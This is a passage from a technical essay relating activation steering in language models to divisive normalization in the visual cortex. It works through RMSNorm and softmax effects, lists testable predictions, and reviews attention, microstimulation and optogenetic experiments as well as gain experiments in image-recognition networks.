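The constant ε is too small to matter, so the rest of the vector, of size R, has the role that σ has in the visual cortex. Amplifying a feature by g has the same effect as lowering R to R/g and leaves the ceiling at 1, so it acts as contrast gain. But most features stay far below the ceiling. With R = 10, doubling a feature raises its normalized strength by 97% if its size is 1, 79% if it is 3 and 26% if it is 10. An experimenter who tested only weak features would see almost the same factor each time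 and might mistake it for response gain.

### The same edit as a rotation

RMSNorm discards a vector's length and keeps its direction. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) concludes that any edit made before RMSNorm is "effectively norm-preserving". Adding a feature rotates the vector toward that feature by less than 180 degrees, within the plane that contains both, and removing a feature rotates the vector until it is perpendicular to that feature.

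In the worked example, the vector starts 17 degrees away from the other content. Doubling the target increases this angle to 31 degrees, and multiplying it by five increases it to 56. After normalization, the target's strength is the sine of the angle and the other content's strength is the cosine, so their squares always sum to one. Rotating the vector toward the target is therefore the same as suppressing its competitors.

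The angle depends on the size of the push relative to the length of the vector. In the Qwen model that Vu and Nguyen examined, the vector grows longer from layer to layer, so a fixed push rotates it less in later layers. They propose choosing the angle directly and rotating the vector within a fixed plane, defined by the feature and one other direction. This in effect reduces the pool from thousands of dimensions to two, because only the second direction shrinks and everything outside the plane keeps its size.

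### Telling division from overlap

Side effects can come from division or from the overlap between feature directions, and the two causes depend differently on steering strength. Take an absent feature, with d·h = 0, in a vector of length R, and add an amount α. Division multiplies every other feature by

1 / √(1 + (α/R)²) ≈ 1 − ½(α/R)²

so the loss at first grows with the square of α. Overlap changes another feature's reading by α times the dot product of the two unit directions, which is linear in α. The table gives both effects on a second feature of size 2, with R = 10 and a dot product of 0.05.

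| Amount added | Effect of division | Effect of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5% | +2.5% |
| 2 | −1.9% | +5% |
| 5 | −10.6% | +12.5% |
| 10 | −29% | +25% |
| 20 | −55% | +50% |

Overlap has the larger effect at low strengths, and division catches up at high ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, positive or negative, so for unrelated features division catches up at a lower strength. When the amount added is 5, the two effects nearly cancel and the second feature is 0.6% stronger. An experimenter who tested only that strength might conclude that steering had no side effect on the second feature.

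Subtracting 5 instead of adding it separates the division effect from the overlap effect. The vector becomes just as long, so the division effect stays the same, but the overlap effect changes sign. The second feature now falls to 78% of its original strength. The average of 101% and 78% is 89%, which is exactly the effect of division alone.

This works only if the target feature is absent at the start. If it already has size 3, as in the earlier example, adding 1 shrinks the other content by 3.1%, while subtracting 1 enlarges it by 2.4%. Later layers can also respond nonlinearly and asymmetrically. Recording the vector's length before and after the edit avoids some of these problems because it measures the division effect directly, which neuroscientists cannot do for a neuron's divisor.

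### Amplifying one token in attention

Attention weights sum to 1, so increasing one token's weight reduces the others. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.2 and an edit triples its numerator. Before renormalization, the weights sum to 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Dividing by 1.4 gives the token a weight of 0.43 and lowers the others' combined weight from 0.8 to 0.57, a loss of 29% for each. This result is also derived from the formula, and it matches the rule for the visual cortex exactly, with f = 0.2 and g = 3.

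The other tokens lose more when the amplified token already had a large weight. If its weight starts at 0.05, tripling the numerator raises it to 0.14, and each of the others loses 9% of its weight. If it starts at 0.8, it rises only to 0.92, but each of the others loses 62%. The relative increase is largest for a weak token, as in the visual cortex. The absolute increase is largest when the starting weight is about 0.37.

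Steering often adds the same vector at every token position. Ignoring RMSNorm and positional encoding, this shifts all the keys equally. For a given query, every score then rises or falls by the same amount, and the division in softmax cancels the change. Attention can still shift because the steering vector also changes the queries. An edit at a single token doesn't cancel this way, because it shifts only that token's key.

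### What steering strength does to the next word

Steering ultimately changes the text through the vocabulary softmax, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove several theorems about this step in a simplified setting. They divide the vocabulary into disjoint sets of tokens, one for each concept, and let each context contain tokens from only one set. A next token is more likely when its concept matches the context's, and nothing else about the context matters. Their model has no layers or RMSNorm. It stores a freely adjustable vector for each context and uses a matrix to convert that vector into token scores. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. They acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of tokens and that real contexts can mix several concepts.

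For each token z, let M(z) be its average log probability after the prompts that express the concept, minus its average after the prompts that do not. Adding a difference-of-means vector with strength α changes the token's probability to

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ_j p(j)·exp(αM(j))

This has the form of the Reynolds and Heeger model with σ = 0. The original probability is the drive, exp(αM) is the attention field and the sum is the pool. Tokens with a negative M have a gain below 1, as in the feature-similarity account of attention.

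For example, suppose a model with a vocabulary of four words is steered toward joy, and M is 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy", 0 for "table" and −1 for "gloomy".

| Strength | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" | "gloomy" | Joyful words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 16% | 54% | 26% | 19% |
| 1 | 8% | 25% | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| 2 | 31% | 38% | 28% | 3% | 69% |
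| 3 | 63% | 28% | 8% | 0.3% | 92% |
| 4 | 85% | 14% | 1% | under 0.1% | 99% |

A token gains probability only while its M is above the current average, which rises as steering gets stronger. Most tokens therefore rise to a single peak and then fall, except those with the highest M, which only rise, and those with the lowest, which only fall. Every off-target token peaks at a lower strength than every target token. Some off-target tokens peak at a negative strength, so they lose probability at any positive strength. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found mostly the same shapes in eleven language models.

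In the table, stronger steering toward joy first makes "happy" more common and then rarer, while the total for joyful words keeps rising. A researcher who counted only "happy" would see the behavior improve and then deteriorate.

Another of their theorems shows that, for small α, the model's average prediction loss on its training data grows with α². A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, so pushing it in either direction can only make it worse. The simplified model has no RMSNorm, so a quadratic rise in total loss is not evidence that normalization causes side effects. A test for that has to use the readings of individual features.

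Their result for extreme strengths does cover real transformers with RMSNorm or LayerNorm. Each block takes a normalized copy of the stream as input, so its output stays within a fixed bound however large α is. As α grows, the added vector αv outweighs everything else in the stream, and the last normalization keeps only its direction. The scores then approach what the model would compute from v alone, whatever the prompt was. Because normalization limits the scores, several tokens can share the probability, whereas in the simplified model it all goes to the tokens with the highest M.

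The last normalization also affects choices between words unrelated to the target. Suppose two such words have scores that differ by 2, so the model prefers the first by 88% to 12%. If steering shrinks the other content by 10.5% before the final step, the difference falls to 1.79 and the preference to 86%. With a shrinkage of 42%, the preference falls to 76%. The model still prefers the first word, but less strongly, as it would at a higher sampling temperature.

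### Where the analogy breaks

RMSNorm divides each token's vector by the root mean square of all its entries, so amplifying a target feature shrinks everything perpendicular to it by the same percentage. In the visual cortex, the pool of neurons that sets the divisor is often tuned, so some competitors are suppressed more than others. If steering a transformer mostly disturbs behaviors closely related to the target, overlap with the target feature is a better explanation than division. Because the entries are squared, a few very large ones can also dominate the divisor, and then amplifying an ordinary feature barely changes it.

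In the Reynolds and Heeger model, the output is the divided response. RMSNorm divides only the copy of the residual stream that a block reads, so the stream itself keeps the full push, and every feature perpendicular to the push keeps its original size. Those features shrink in the normalized copy each time a block reads the stream, but the loss does not accumulate in the stream. The loss should also fade as later layers lengthen the vector. A push of 5 shrinks the other content by 10.6% when that content has size 10, and by 0.8% when it has size 40.

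For the same reason, a rotation that preserves the vector's length differs from adding a vector. The next block reads the same thing in both cases, but the rotation shrinks the other content in the stream, so later outputs outweigh that content more easily. This may be why *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that strictly preserving the length can harm fluency at high strengths, even though concepts lie mainly in a vector's direction.

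Later layers may also undo part of an edit. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, with a typical cosine of about −0.2. As they scaled one layer's output up to double its size, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer canceled the previous output almost completely along some directions but strengthened it by about half along others.

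Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may have to overcome this correction, which would help explain why some features need extreme amplification. The correction began to weaken once they more than doubled a layer's output, so the effect of steering could start small and then grow quickly. RMSNorm alone would not produce this pattern, although the final softmax can. Their evidence is indirect because they amplified whole layer outputs, not steering vectors. They also found no such correction in GPT-2, yet Turner and colleagues still had to enlarge their vectors in that model.

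Overlap has no counterpart in the Reynolds and Heeger equations, where attention to one neuron leaves the drives of the others unchanged. A feature's strength can also be negative, unlike a firing rate. If the target starts at −3 and the other content has size 10, adding 3 to the target shortens the vector and makes everything else about 4% stronger.

Adding a vector resembles electrical stimulation more than attention, because both the vector and an electrode can produce activity without a stimulus. The distinction is less clear at a softmax, where adding to a score multiplies the numerator of its probability. The same edit can therefore resemble stimulation in the residual stream and attention in the final probabilities.

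### Testable predictions

1. The target levels off as strength increases. Once the push is many times longer than the original vector, extra strength changes almost nothing, and the prompt stops affecting the output.

2. At the next normalization, all features perpendicular to the push shrink by the same percentage. If the target was absent, the loss is about 11% when the push is half as long as the vector and 29% when it is equally long. A random direction of the same length has the same effect.

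3. Side effects from overlap grow in proportion to strength and change sign when the push does. Side effects from division grow with the square of strength at first and keep their sign.

4. Scaling a feature has its largest relative effect when the feature is weak but present. Adding a fixed amount to a word's score changes its probability most, in percentage points, when the model is undecided.

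5. Strong steering makes unrelated choices less decisive before it reverses any of them.

6. The loss from division is greatest just after the edited layer and fades as the residual stream grows longer.

7. Words mildly associated with the target become more common and then rarer, while the most strongly associated words keep rising. Off-target words peak earlier.

8. Holding each RMSNorm divisor at its unsteered value removes the side effects that division causes and leaves those from overlap. Restoring the steered vector to its original length does not remove them, because the next RMSNorm ignores length.

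## Experiments on brains, what attention and direct stimulation change besides the target

Neuroscientists have tested the normalization theory in animals and people for more than twenty years. In most of their experiments, attention supplies the gain, so the experimenters have to infer how large it was and how widely it applied. In others, they activate neurons directly with an electrode or light, which is closer to adding a steering vector.

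### Weak and strong stimuli

Attention should help most, in relative terms, when a stimulus is faint. *Attention Increases Sensitivity of V4 Neurons* (Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone, 2000) tested this on 84 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys looked at a central dot while gratings flashed on both sides, one of them inside the neuron's receptive field. A cue showed which side to attend to, and the monkeys had to release a bar when a target appeared there. Contrast varied at random from one grating to the next, so the monkeys could not plan to try harder for the faint ones.

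When a grating was close to the lowest contrast that would drive a neuron, attention increased the neuron's response, measured from its resting level, by 72%. At the highest contrast the increase was 9%, too small to distinguish from chance. Some gratings were too faint to make a neuron respond when the monkey attended elsewhere, but the neuron responded clearly when the monkey attended to them. Overall, attending to a grating had about the same effect as raising its contrast by 51%.

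The neurons could have fired faster at high contrast, so a limit on their firing rate does not explain why attention had only a small effect there. The researchers had deliberately used gratings that the neurons did not prefer, and the preferred gratings drove them about 29% harder. Attention also raised firing slightly when the screen was blank. A gain on the background activity of a neuron's inputs could produce this increase, but a gain on the stimulus alone could not, since there was no stimulus to multiply.

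Williford and Maunsell's *Effects of Spatial Attention on Contrast Response Functions in Macaque Area V4* (2006) complicates this result. They recorded from 131 neurons, also in two monkeys, and found that a change in contrast gain and a fixed multiplication of the response described the data about equally well. The decline from about 80% at low contrast to 20% at high contrast comes from only part of their sample, the neurons whose responses leveled off. Reynolds and Heeger concentrated on these neurons because a response that is still rising at the highest contrast can't be used to tell the two accounts apart. The relative benefit probably shrinks as contrast rises, but its size at high contrast is uncertain.

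Daliri and colleagues found that attention multiplied responses in MT by the same factor whether dots moved coherently or mostly at random, so weak evidence doesn't always gain the most. Normalization could explain why coherence and contrast differ. Lowering a grating's contrast removes activity from the normalization pool. Lowering the coherence of moving dots only changes their directions, and every dot still contributes to the pool, so the divisor and the benefit of attention should both stay about the same. A residual stream is more like the moving dots, because it contains plenty of other content even when the target feature is weak. Scaling a feature in a language model may therefore usually produce a nearly constant gain.

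### The stimulus that the monkey ignores

A drop in the response to a competing stimulus is harder to measure, because the animal ignores that stimulus. In *Attentional Modulation Strength in Cortical Area MT Depends on Stimulus Contrast*, Martínez-Trujillo and Treue (2002) placed two patterns of moving dots inside the receptive field of an MT neuron and a matching pair outside it. In each pair, one pattern moved in the neuron's preferred direction and the other in the opposite direction.

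The monkeys always attended to a pattern moving in the non-preferred direction, either inside or outside the receptive field. The researchers kept these patterns at full brightness to keep the task equally hard. They varied only the contrast of the preferred pattern, which the monkeys had no reason to watch. Because the attended direction was the same in both conditions, any difference had to come from where the monkeys attended.

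When attention moved inside the receptive field, the neuron responded less to the ignored pattern. That pattern needed about 50% more contrast to produce half of the maximum response, but the maximum did not change reliably. The response to a high-contrast ignored pattern therefore fell much less than the response to a weaker one, as the normalization model predicts. A ceiling on the neuron's firing rate could not explain this, because attention was lowering the response.

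In the simplest version of the model, with a fixed increase in the divisor, the percentage loss should be largest at the lowest contrast, but the recorded loss peaked at intermediate contrasts. The researchers had few measurements at low contrast, and any firing that did not depend on the preferred pattern would also hide a loss there.

The evidence also comes from only 34 of the 63 recordings that Martínez-Trujillo and Treue made. In the others, the neurons needed more contrast than the display offered to reach half their maximum response. A change in contrast gain fitted 25 of the 34 better, and a change in response gain fitted the other 9. The experiment did not test whether the monkeys saw the ignored pattern less well.

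The suppression can also extend beyond the attended location. According to *Feature attention for binocular disparity in primate area MT*, attending to upward motion lowers the responses of MT neurons that prefer downward motion even when the attended stimulus is outside their receptive fields. The nearest equivalent in a language model is steering a feature at every token position.

### Changing the spread of attention

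The normalization model can explain the conflicting recordings if the animals spread their attention differently. In *When size matters*, Herrmann, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2010) set out to control that spread in people. Observers looked at a central point while two gratings appeared, one on each side, and then judged the orientation of one of them. Before the gratings appeared, a cue indicated the side of the grating to be judged, the other side, or neither.

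In one condition the gratings were small and could appear at any of five places on each side, which should make people spread their attention. In the other they were large and always appeared in the same place. The model predicts a change in contrast gain for the small gratings and a change in response gain for the large ones. The researchers measured performance as d′, the sensitivity of signal detection theory, at several contrasts. For small gratings and a brief cue that draws attention involuntarily, the fitted curves gave these values:

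| | Correct side cued | Neutral cue | Wrong side cued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast needed for half of the maximum d′ | 22.5% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| Maximum d′ | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.46 |

With small gratings, the cue changed the contrast people needed to reach half their maximum d′, while the differences in maximum d′ were not statistically reliable. With large gratings, the cue changed the maximum but not the half-maximum contrast. So the spread of attention and the size of the stimulus can together change one kind of gain into the other, as the model predicts.

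The table also shows that people needed about 14% more contrast when the cue pointed to the wrong side than when it was neutral. Attending to one grating made them worse at judging the other. This is a behavioral counterpart of competitor suppression, although withdrawing attention from the uncued side could produce the same effect without a shared divisor.

Herrmann and colleagues also scanned observers' brains and found that attention spread more widely across the primary visual cortex (V1) when the position was uncertain. This is better evidence about the attention field than most studies have, but they collected it only for voluntary attention. Each of the two behavioral experiments had four participants, one of whom took part in both, and most completed between 9,000 and 15,000 trials. The data therefore measure each person precisely but give less information about how much people differ.

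The experiment also changed grating size and uncertainty about position together, so it can't show how much each contributed. For voluntary attention, the data did not rule out a change in response gain in both conditions. Inferring neural changes from d′ also assumes that noise stays constant as responses grow. If noise grows with the response, as it does in single neurons, the same d′ curves could come from different neural changes.

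Herrmann, Heeger and Carrasco (2012) extended the test to feature-based attention by cueing an orientation instead of a place. The normalization model predicts response gain whether people attend to a narrow or a wide range of orientations, and their results agreed. This case is more relevant to steering, which usually amplifies a feature rather than a location. But the question is not settled. Schwedhelm and colleagues, who varied the coherence of moving dots instead of contrast, later found that when people attended to a narrow range of directions, attention acted like an increase in coherence as well as producing response gain.

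### What attention does to perception

Attention can make perception less accurate even when it makes a stimulus easier to detect. In *Attention alters appearance*, Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) flashed a cue near one of two places just before a grating appeared at each, then asked people to report the tilt of whichever grating looked higher in contrast. People chose the cued grating too often, and a cued grating at 22% contrast looked about as strong as an uncued one at 28%.

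This could mean that the cued grating looked stronger, or only that people tended to choose the cued side when unsure. Schneider and Komlos (2008) instead asked people whether the two gratings were equal in contrast. They found no reliable effect of the cue and concluded that it had biased people's decisions without changing how the gratings looked. Anton-Erxleben, Abrams and Carrasco (2010) compared the two questions and found a shift in apparent contrast with both, along with several flaws in the equality question. Their result favors a real change in appearance. Still, the dispute shows how easily a shift in the decision criterion can be mistaken for a change in perception, even when the task is designed to avoid this.

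The benefit of attention can also reverse with time. In *When sustained attention impairs perception* (2006), Ling and Carrasco measured people's contrast sensitivity as they kept attending to a stimulus, and found that attention improved sensitivity at first but later impaired it. The researchers had reasoned that if attention acts like a stronger stimulus, it should also produce stronger adaptation, the loss of response that follows long exposure. The impairment therefore affects the attended stimulus itself and need not involve competition. A language model with fixed weights has no neurons that tire, so it may not show this effect.

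Störmer and Alvarez (2014), in *Feature-based attention elicits surround suppression in feature space*, tested whether attending to one color suppresses the brain's response to similar colors. They recorded electrical responses to colors that flickered at different rates, so the response to each could be measured separately. When people attended to red, the response to red grew, but the response to orange fell below the response to yellow. The suppression also reached unattended parts of the visual field.

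An untuned pool, such as the one in RMSNorm, would instead lower orange and yellow by the same percentage. In a language model, amplifying one feature would usually also strengthen the features most similar to it, because their directions overlap. If steering toward one behavior suppressed the most similar behaviors most, the cause would probably be later layers that had learned to separate them.

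Attention can also exaggerate changes. Mehrpour, Martínez-Trujillo and Treue (2020), in *Attention amplifies neural representations of changes in sensory input at the expense of perceptual accuracy*, recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys that had to detect a change in the direction of moving dots. Attention enlarged the change in the neural signal more than adaptation alone would. In a separate test, people overestimated such changes in direction. Larger differences are easier to detect, so this distortion may help with the monkeys' task, though it would hurt in a task that rewarded accurate estimates. The link between the two findings is indirect, because the recordings came from monkeys and the judgments came from people.

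### Electrical stimulation of motion neurons

Neighboring neurons in MT tend to respond most strongly to similar directions of motion, so a weak current at one point adds a fairly specific motion signal. In *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992) trained monkeys to judge which of two opposite directions a noisy pattern of dots was moving in. On half of the trials, the researchers stimulated neurons that responded most strongly to one of those directions. Stimulation changed the monkeys' choices significantly in 89 of 139 experiments, and in 86 of those 89 it shifted choices toward the stimulated neurons' direction.

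Chen, Benvenuti and colleagues (2022), in *Similar neural and perceptual masking effects of low-power optogenetic stimulation*, stress that the monkeys in such experiments earned rewards only for reporting the real motion. The current influenced their reports even though this lost them rewards, which suggests that they could not tell the added signal from real motion.

Microstimulation thus strongly affects the targeted behavior, but a bias toward one direction is not an improvement. If the current adds the same evidence on every trial, it only shifts the criterion. The task also offered only two answers, so the monkeys could not report whether the dots seemed faster or fainter, and the experiment could reveal hardly any off-target effects.

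### Adding activity with light

Optogenetics gives experimenters more control over which neurons receive the extra activity. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen cells, and light then makes those cells fire. In *Optogenetic Activation of Normalization in Alert Macaque Visual Cortex*, Nassi, Avery and colleagues (2015) used this method to test whether normalization still operates when the activity is artificial. They put the protein almost exclusively into excitatory neurons in V1 of two monkeys, shone a laser on the cortex for a fifth of a second, and recorded from single neurons or small groups of neurons at 249 sites.

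The laser alone raised activity at 137 sites and lowered it at 23. The method could not inhibit neurons directly, so the decreases must have come through other neurons that the excited ones activated. The count of 23 probably understates the suppression, because a neuron that is nearly silent cannot fire much less.

The researchers then showed gratings while the laser was on. At the 93 sites that responded to both the laser and the gratings, the median response to the two together was 67% of the sum of the separate responses. The laser reduced the response to the grating at 30 sites, including 11 where the laser alone had raised activity. Stimulation that excites a neuron by itself can therefore weaken its response to a visual stimulus.

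Nassi and colleagues explained this with a normalization equation in which the laser adds one term to the numerator and another to the divisor. Suppose that a weak grating gives a numerator of 1 and a divisor of 3, while a strong one gives 8 and 10. These numbers are invented for illustration. Let the laser add 2 to the numerator and 4 to the divisor:

| | Without laser | With laser |
|---|---|---|
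| Weak grating | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Strong grating | 8/10 = 0.80 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

The laser pulls both responses toward 0.5, the ratio of the terms it adds (2/4), so it raises responses below 0.5 and lowers those above it. Many of the recordings showed this pattern, with the laser raising responses at low contrast and raising them less, or lowering them, at high contrast.

Adding a steering vector can have a similar effect on a feature that overlaps slightly with the target. If a residual vector of length 10 has no component along the target's direction, adding 5 along that direction makes RMSNorm shrink everything by 10.6% relative to the unsteered case. A second feature whose direction has a dot product of 0.05 with the target's gains 0.25 before normalization. Its normalized strength rises by about 34% if its original size was 0.5, but falls by about 8% if its original size was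 8. A side effect measured only on prompts where a feature is weak could therefore have the opposite sign on prompts where the feature is strong.

The normalization equation explained an average of 82% of the variation in responses and fitted better than a model in which the laser added or subtracted a constant. However, the researchers fitted the laser's two terms separately for each recording, which gave the equation considerable flexibility to match the data. A further test, using a protein that silences excitatory neurons, gave weaker support. It covered only nine recordings in one monkey, and the constant model fitted about as well. In seven of the nine, the fitted suppression increased even though the light was removing excitation, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the equation.

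Activity remained unusual after the light went off. *Inferring neural circuit properties from optogenetic stimulation* (Avery, Nassi and Reynolds, 2018) helped to explain why, using a simulated network of 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory neurons. Strong feedback inhibition was enough to make some neurons fire more during stimulation and others less. To reproduce the dip in firing after the light ended, the network also needed slow synapses, with time constants of 100 to 200 milliseconds. The simulation predicted that a protein that switches off faster would leave a quicker and deeper dip, and recordings confirmed this. Avery and colleagues fitted the network to recordings from the 2015 experiment, so it shows how that suppression could arise but is not an independent replication.

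The effects of light also spread beyond the illuminated patch. In *Optogenetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex drives activity* (Ortiz-Rios, Agayby and colleagues, 2023), brain scans of monkeys showed that stimulating V1 raised activity in V4, MT and the frontal eye fields, among other areas. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, silencing neurons with light lowered firing by about 25% at the illuminated site and changed responses elsewhere in the network in varied ways.

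Averages can hide such changes. *Mechanisms underlying reshuffling of visual responses by optogenetic stimulation* (Sanzeni, Palmigiano and colleagues, 2022) reports that stimulating excitatory neurons in V1 of mice and monkeys strongly changed the activity of individual neurons, with some firing more and others less, but barely changed the distribution of firing rates across the population. A researcher who steers a language model and checks only its average score on a set of tasks could miss large changes in the same way.

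### When stimulation hides a real target

Nassi and colleagues recorded from monkeys that only had to keep their eyes still, so their recordings could not show whether stimulation affects what an animal sees. Chen and colleagues tested this with much weaker light. Two monkeys watched for a small white spot that appeared at a known place on half the trials. They looked at the spot if they saw it and kept their eyes on a central point if they did not. In some blocks, light stimulated V1 on every trial. The monkeys earned a reward only for answering correctly about the spot, so they gained nothing by responding to the light.

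Both monkeys needed a brighter spot to detect it during stimulation, even though the stimulated neurons were the ones that normally respond to the spot. In one session the detection threshold rose by 35%. Six weeks later, the same light power produced a much larger neural response, and the threshold rose by 64%.

The loss occurs because the response levels off as drive increases. The table shows the response at different amounts of constant added drive, calculated with the normalization model's contrast equation. The maximum response is 100, the half-maximum contrast is 0.2, and a faint target adds 0.05 to the drive.

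| Added drive | Target absent | Target present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 55.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 75 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

Added drive makes the response much higher but nearly eliminates the difference between responses with and without the target. If the noise stays the same, d′ falls too. In the simplest account of steering, adding a constant shifts the criterion without changing d′, but that holds only while the response is linear. Once the response begins to level off, adding more of the target feature can make a system worse at detecting whether the target is present.

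Chen and colleagues also recorded the brain's response, using a protein that glows when neurons are active. Stimulation cut the response to the spot by about half in the first of the two sessions and removed almost all of it in the second. These images show that the visual and artificial signals combined to less than their sum, but they don't prove that normalization was the reason because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the light may have pushed some neurons close to their maximum firing rate.

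The two monkeys made different mistakes. The first mainly missed spots that were there, and its false alarms rose only slightly. The second mainly reported spots that were not there, and its hit rate fell less. Both became worse at the task and more willing to report a spot, though the first monkey's increased willingness was clear only at the higher light power. Counting only misses would have shown a large effect in the first monkey and a modest one in the second. Two monkeys are too few to tell which pattern is more common.

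Stimulation impaired detection much less when the spot appeared 0.6 degrees away for one monkey and 0.7 for the other, about a third of a thumb's width at arm's length. The light still covered the neurons for that place, but they lacked the light-sensitive protein. General distraction is therefore an unlikely explanation for the impairment. Because the monkeys did only one task, the experiment provides little evidence about side effects on other visual abilities, such as judging color or motion.

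The experiment also shows two ways to misjudge a side effect. One is to treat the light's power setting as the dose, since the same power had such different effects six weeks apart. The other is to treat the images as a full measure of the damage. In the second monkey, even the weakest light nearly erased the visible response to the spot, yet the monkey could still do the task. The imaging averaged over many neurons and could not reach the deeper layers of the cortex, so it must have missed some of the information the monkey used. Likewise, a steered model may still be using a feature's information even if the feature seems to vanish from its activations.

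In *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation*, researchers used light to excite inhibitory neurons in V1, which quieted the neurons around them. This also made monkeys less sensitive to stimuli at the corresponding place in the visual field. Adding activity and removing it can thus have the same effect on behavior, and telling them apart requires neural recordings.

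In another experiment, stimulating V1 helped monkeys detect very dim gratings on a dark background (Andrei, Pojoga and colleagues, 2019, as described by Chen and colleagues). Detection improved slightly when the grating's orientation was close to the one the stimulated neurons preferred, and did not change when it was far from it. The average responses to the grating and to the stimulating light did not interfere with each other. Stimulation made the fluctuations of pairs of neurons less correlated, which can raise sensitivity by reducing shared noise. The dim display may have kept the neurons well below the level at which responses flatten. But the background was also more than a hundred times darker than the one Chen and colleagues used, and the stimuli and recording methods differed, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the opposite effects on detection.

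## Experiments on networks trained to see and listen

In an artificial network trained to recognize images or speech, researchers can set the gain directly instead of inferring it from recordings. They can also measure every unit's activity and count every mistake. Some of these networks have no normalization step (division by pooled activity). If amplifying a feature still has side effects in those networks, normalization can't be the cause.

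### Amplifying what responds to a category

VGG-16 is a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its 13 convolutional layers each apply a set of learned filters across the whole image. Each filter outputs a feature map, a grid of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance* (Lindsay and Miller, 2018) used this network to test the feature-similarity gain model, in which attention raises the gain of neurons that prefer the attended feature and lowers the gain of the others.

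Twenty separate detectors, for categories such as toasters and bathtubs, replaced the network's final layer. They were trained on ordinary photographs and tested on harder images, which were either two photographs merged into one or arrays of four photographs. Each detector had to indicate whether its category was present. Half the images contained the category, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Without attention, accuracy was 64.4% on merged images and 55.6% on arrays.

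For every feature map, the researchers calculated a tuning value f: the map's average response to the category, minus its average response to all the categories, divided by the standard deviation of its responses. They then multiplied the map's activity by

gain = 1 + βf

where β is the strength of attention. With β = 0.75, a map with a tuning value of 1 has a gain of 1.75, and a map with a tuning value of −0.5 has a gain of 0.625.

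At the last convolutional layer, these gains raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on merged images and 22.8 on arrays. Both figures are best cases, because the researchers used whichever strength worked best for each category. Gains at early layers helped much less, and applying them at all layers together was no better than at one. Scaling all activity regardless of tuning did not produce the benefit. In general, multiplying worked better than adding, and turning some maps up and others down worked better than only turning maps up.

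At the last layer, moderate gains produced many more hits and only a few more false alarms. Accuracy peaked near β = 0.75, which changed activity by 28.5% on average. With stronger gains, false alarms kept rising until the detectors did worse than they had without attention.

Overlap is a likely explanation for those false alarms. A feature map that responds to toasters probably responds a little to other shiny boxes, and a large enough gain turns that weak response into a detection. Division can't explain the false alarms, because nothing in the modified network divides by pooled activity and the detectors do not compete with one another.

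The improvement at moderate strength was more than a shift in the decision criterion. When Lindsay and Miller lowered the detectors' thresholds instead of applying gains, the tradeoff between hits and false alarms was worse. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on tool calls, by contrast, adding a constant to one word's score usually worked as well as steering. One difference is that the gains changed how much each feature map contributed to the decision, so they could weaken the features of a distracting object, which a change in threshold can't do.

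The kind of attention still mattered in a further task, where the network had to detect a striped pattern of a given orientation in a given quarter of the image. Attending to the orientation lowered the criterion more, while attending to the place raised sensitivity more. Amplifying a feature pushes the representation of every image toward the target, even when the image lacks it. The differences between stimuli grow when a place is amplified, because the response to whatever is there is enlarged. Most steering is closer to amplifying a feature.

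With gains of a plausible size, the network reproduced the effects of attention on people's performance. A 5% change in activity altered the network's hits and false alarms about as much as cues altered people's in published experiments. The match was worse for a monkey experiment, where reproducing the effect took a change of about 12% in the network, but the activity of the recorded V4 neurons had changed by only 3.6%.

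### What a unit responds to and what it causes

The weak results at early layers led Lindsay and Miller to compare each feature map's tuning with its effect on the answer. They measured the effect with gradients, which give the change in the network's error when a unit's activity rises slightly. The correlation between tuning and effect was about 0.2 in the first layers and about 0.5 in the last, where tuning accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in effect.

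In the last four convolutional layers, increasing the activity of some maps that responded strongly to a category made the network less likely to detect that category. For example, suppose two maps both respond to a toaster with an activity of 3, and the toaster score is twice the first map's activity minus the second's. The score is 6 − 3 = 3. Doubling both maps raises it to 6, but doubling only the second lowers it to 0. If the second map responds even more strongly to microwaves, subtracting its activity helps the network tell toasters from microwaves.

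The researchers then set the gains using gradients instead of tuning. Both methods worked equally well at the last layers, but gradient-based gains did significantly better in the middle of the network (layers 5 to 8 for merged images and 5 to 9 for arrays).

Activity in later layers helped to explain the difference. When the researchers amplified maps tuned to one orientation, later maps tuned to it did not become selectively more active, and the pattern faded from layer to layer. Gradient-based gains looked little like feature-similarity gain where the researchers applied them, but produced a clear pattern of that kind by the final layer. A neuroscientist who records feature-similarity gain in one brain area therefore can't tell whether attention acted there according to tuning or acted earlier by some other rule.

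A unit's effect also depends on the task. A person might attend to vertical stripes either to report whether any are present or to name their color. The tuning values are the same in both tasks, but in the network, the gradients for two tasks of this kind were almost uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated. The best units to amplify for one task were therefore poor choices for the other.

Gradients are limited too, because they describe the effects of small changes, and a large gain may act differently. Still, the gap between what a network represents and how it uses that information is a reason for caution about steering vectors, since a difference of means measures only what the model represents.

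### Costs that grow with attention

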